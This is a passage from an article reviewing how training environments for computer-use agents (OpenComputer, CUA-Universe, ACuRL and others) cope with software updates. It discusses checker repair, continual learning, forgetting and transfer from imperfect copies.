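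Even this method needs substitutes. Of about 16,600 programs the researchers found in use across the US economy, only about 3,400 were free, ran without an online account and needed no special hardware. For the rest, they looked for the closest program that met those conditions. An agent may therefore practise in a free accounting program and later work in a paid one, a bigger change than most redesigns.

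*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the checkers for its desktop programs. For each program, a coding agent writes a checker that reads the program's state through the most reliable route, such as the debugging connection for a browser, the scripting interface for LibreOffice, or a settings database or saved file for other programs. To test the checker, the system has an agent try some fairly easy tasks, and the checker and a language model judge the results separately. When they disagree and the checker is at fault, the coding agent repairs it and runs it again on the same saved result.

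In 450 such trials, the checker and the language model reached different verdicts on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to checker errors and repaired 68, most of them on the first try. On another 120 attempts, the checkers' agreement with human reviewers rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, while the model agreed with the reviewers on only 95 of the 120, or 79%. The checkers did better than the model, but the method relies on the model's fairly unreliable judgments to decide where to look for errors. It will miss any mistake that the model and the checker both make.

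*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents both a screen and a set of commands for each of 16 programs. An installer agent sets up each program in a virtual machine and saves the steps so that others can repeat them. The system then uses the program's own commands where they exist, wraps its scripting functions in simpler ones, and generates new commands to fill the gaps. If a command changes a file that is open on the screen, additional code refreshes the window.

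### What an update would undo

None of these environments has to change as soon as an application is updated, because the old version still runs. The table lists what a developer would have to do to move each one to the new version. Its entries are inferred from how the systems work, not measured.

| System | What should survive | What needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Echoverse | The database and most tasks, if only the design changes | The changed pages and features, then the tests of claims and tasks |
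| Gym-Anything | The data and the hidden facts used for marking | The installation, any set-up script that fails, and the check of each starting screen |
| OpenComputer | Checks that read a stable file format or scripting interface | Checks that read renamed settings or a reorganised database, then the trials on real attempts |
| CUA-Universe | Tasks whose features still exist | The installation, broken commands, and the code that refreshes the window |

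Real programs are easier to keep current than imitations, because the developer gets any redesign by installing the new version. With an imitation, somebody first has to notice what has changed in the original and describe it.

Scripts are also easier to update than a saved virtual machine, which Aggarwal and colleagues criticise because nobody can inspect it or reuse parts of it. But scripts can bring in updates by accident. One of their example scripts installs LibreOffice without specifying a version, so rebuilding the environment on a newer system could produce a different one. Specifying the version would prevent this.

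OpenComputer's repair loop looks the most useful after an update, because it can find checks written for the way a program used to store its data. The developer would have to record new attempts first, because the saved results come from the old release. CUA-Universe has the most parts that can break, though an agent may still be able to finish a task through the screen if a command stops working.

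All four teams also either train on recordings of a stronger model doing tasks or suggest using their environments to make such recordings. When the software changes, the recordings still show the old interface, so the stronger model would have to repeat the tasks in the new version. This takes computing time but little human effort, as long as the tasks and checkers still work.

### An agent that practises on the changed software

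*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACuRL, a method that instead updates the agent. Tianci Xue also led the re-check of Mind2Web, with a partly different team.

They first measured how much an agent's score drops when its environment changes. They ran tasks from OSWorld's usual set-up on the newest LibreOffice (version 26), on the much older version 4 with its very different interface, on Windows instead of Ubuntu, and on a smaller 1,280 by 800 pixel screen. Scores fell in every case, by up to 51% of their original value.

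A large relative loss can amount to only a few tasks when a model solves few to begin with. The researchers tested their remedy for these changes on LibreOffice Calc, where their two models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, had solved only 6.5% and 15.3% of the 107 tasks in the usual set-up. If Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 51%, it would solve about eight fewer tasks. Each score is an average of three runs, so a loss of that size would be hard to attribute to chance.

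To adapt, the agent goes through a cycle that needs no human examples:

1. The agent explores the program freely, trying its menus and controls. It also looks through real documents from the web, such as slide decks, without changing them.
2. GPT-5 reads the recordings and writes 256 tasks that suit what the agent saw.
3. The agent practises by reinforcement learning. A model-based judge, CUAJudge, compares the state before and after each attempt and must cite evidence for every requirement it considers met.
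4. GPT-5 then adjusts the tasks. If the agent succeeds on more than 70% of attempts at a task, the next version is harder. If it succeeds on fewer than 30%, GPT-5 splits the task into simpler ones.

The agent went through three rounds. An early task in the presentation program was to rename a slide, and a later one was to draw a connector from the tip of a pyramid to a piece of text.

Because the tasks come from the current version of the program, they can't require a menu that the last release removed, and the judge stores no positions or setting names that could become outdated. Human reviewers found 94% of a sample of 144 tasks valid and agreed with the judge on 93.7% of 288 attempts. The method still relies on a stronger model, however, because GPT-5 writes the tasks. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote them instead, the score for presentations after one round was 29.5% rather than 30.8%.

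### What the agent gained and what it forgot

After the agent's surroundings changed, training raised its Calc scores by up to 145% for the new software versions and the move to Windows, and by up to 77% for the smaller screen. A 145% rise from 7.5% gives 18.4%. As the next table shows, training would have improved the agent's Calc skills even if nothing had changed, so only part of the recovery is adaptation. Training one agent on the old version and another on the new, then testing both on the new one, would separate adaptation from general improvement.

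The table gives success rates in the usual set-up, before training and after three rounds in the program concerned.

| Program (number of tasks) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Impress, presentations (107) | 31.1% → 40.7% | 27.0% → 39.2% |
| Calc, spreadsheets (107) | 6.5% → 9.0% | 15.3% → 24.2% |
| Writer, documents (83) | 15.7% → 22.5% | 18.9% → 30.1% |
| Thunderbird, email (15) | 35.5% → 57.8% | 51.1% → 80.0% |
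| KAlgebra, mathematics (31) | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Celestia, astronomy (33) | 17.2% → 24.2% | 10.1% → 18.2% |

Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, and their figures for Qwen support this. Qwen reached 39.2% in Impress and still scored 37.3% there after training in four more programs, one after another. UI-TARS forgot more. Its Impress score fell from 40.7% to 36.7% after training in KAlgebra, and to 33.9% after Calc, so it lost about 70% of what it had gained. Its average over all six programs still rose, so the average doesn't show this loss.

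In TimeWarp, training an agent to imitate recordings from one design and then another caused clear forgetting. Reinforcement learning may cause less, as it left about 80% of the model's parameters practically unchanged here. However, these forgetting results compare different programs, not successive versions of one program. An employee who works in two offices that use different releases would need to know whether an agent that has learned the new release can still use the old one.

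The fees for GPT-5 and the judge are about $138 per program, on top of the use of eight high-end graphics processors. That would be a small price for keeping an agent current, but the method also needs up to 128 virtual machines that researchers can reset at will. Like ordinary training, it therefore can't run on the live version of Slack. For software that runs only on someone else's servers, the laboratory would have to update its copy before the agent could learn the new design.

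### How exact a copy has to be

Shi and colleagues object that agents trained on artificial web pages face a gap when they move to actual software. If small differences between a copy and the real application ruined what an agent had learned, copies would be of little use for training, and an ageing copy would stop being useful once the real application was redesigned. One reply is that an imperfect copy still teaches habits that work anywhere, such as reading a form before submitting it.

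The measured results mostly support the reply. Training on WebHarbor's copies led to a higher score on the live sites than training on live sites did, although the tasks differed, and the Echoverse model improved on sites it had never seen. In ACuRL, Qwen's score in Writer rose from 18.9% to 30.1% after practice in Writer, and to 28.5% after practice in KAlgebra, a plotting program that looks nothing like it. If most of a gain can carry over between such different programs, a slightly wrong button in a copy is unlikely to destroy it. Gains don't carry over this well for every model, however. The same practice in KAlgebra raised UI-TARS's score in Writer by only 1.2 points.

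Results from real programs also show that skills can carry over to a different interface. Shi and colleagues trained a small model on recordings from their 16 programs. It gained 39.3 points on new tasks in eight of those programs, and 7.8 points on OSWorld-MCP, where it had to call tools in a form it had not practised. On OSWorld, it scored 16.8 points higher than when working only through the screen, but eight of the training programs came from OSWorld, so this is weaker evidence of transfer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a model trained on some of their programs did better on others, and that training on more programs helped.

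The objection is stronger when a copy behaves differently from the original. An agent that trains with a broken guest control may learn to avoid it, and will then avoid it on the real site too. The comparison of shallow and deep environments also supports this, though it used very few tasks. A laboratory with a limited budget would therefore do better to copy how an application responds than to match its current colours and layout.

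None of these experiments varies how much the copy differs from the original while keeping the tasks the same. Researchers could test this with an application they can install in several releases, as Deskif-Bench does. They could train one agent on last year's release and another on this year's, with equal numbers of recordings, and test both on this year's. The difference in scores would give a first estimate of how much less useful a copy becomes for training after a year.
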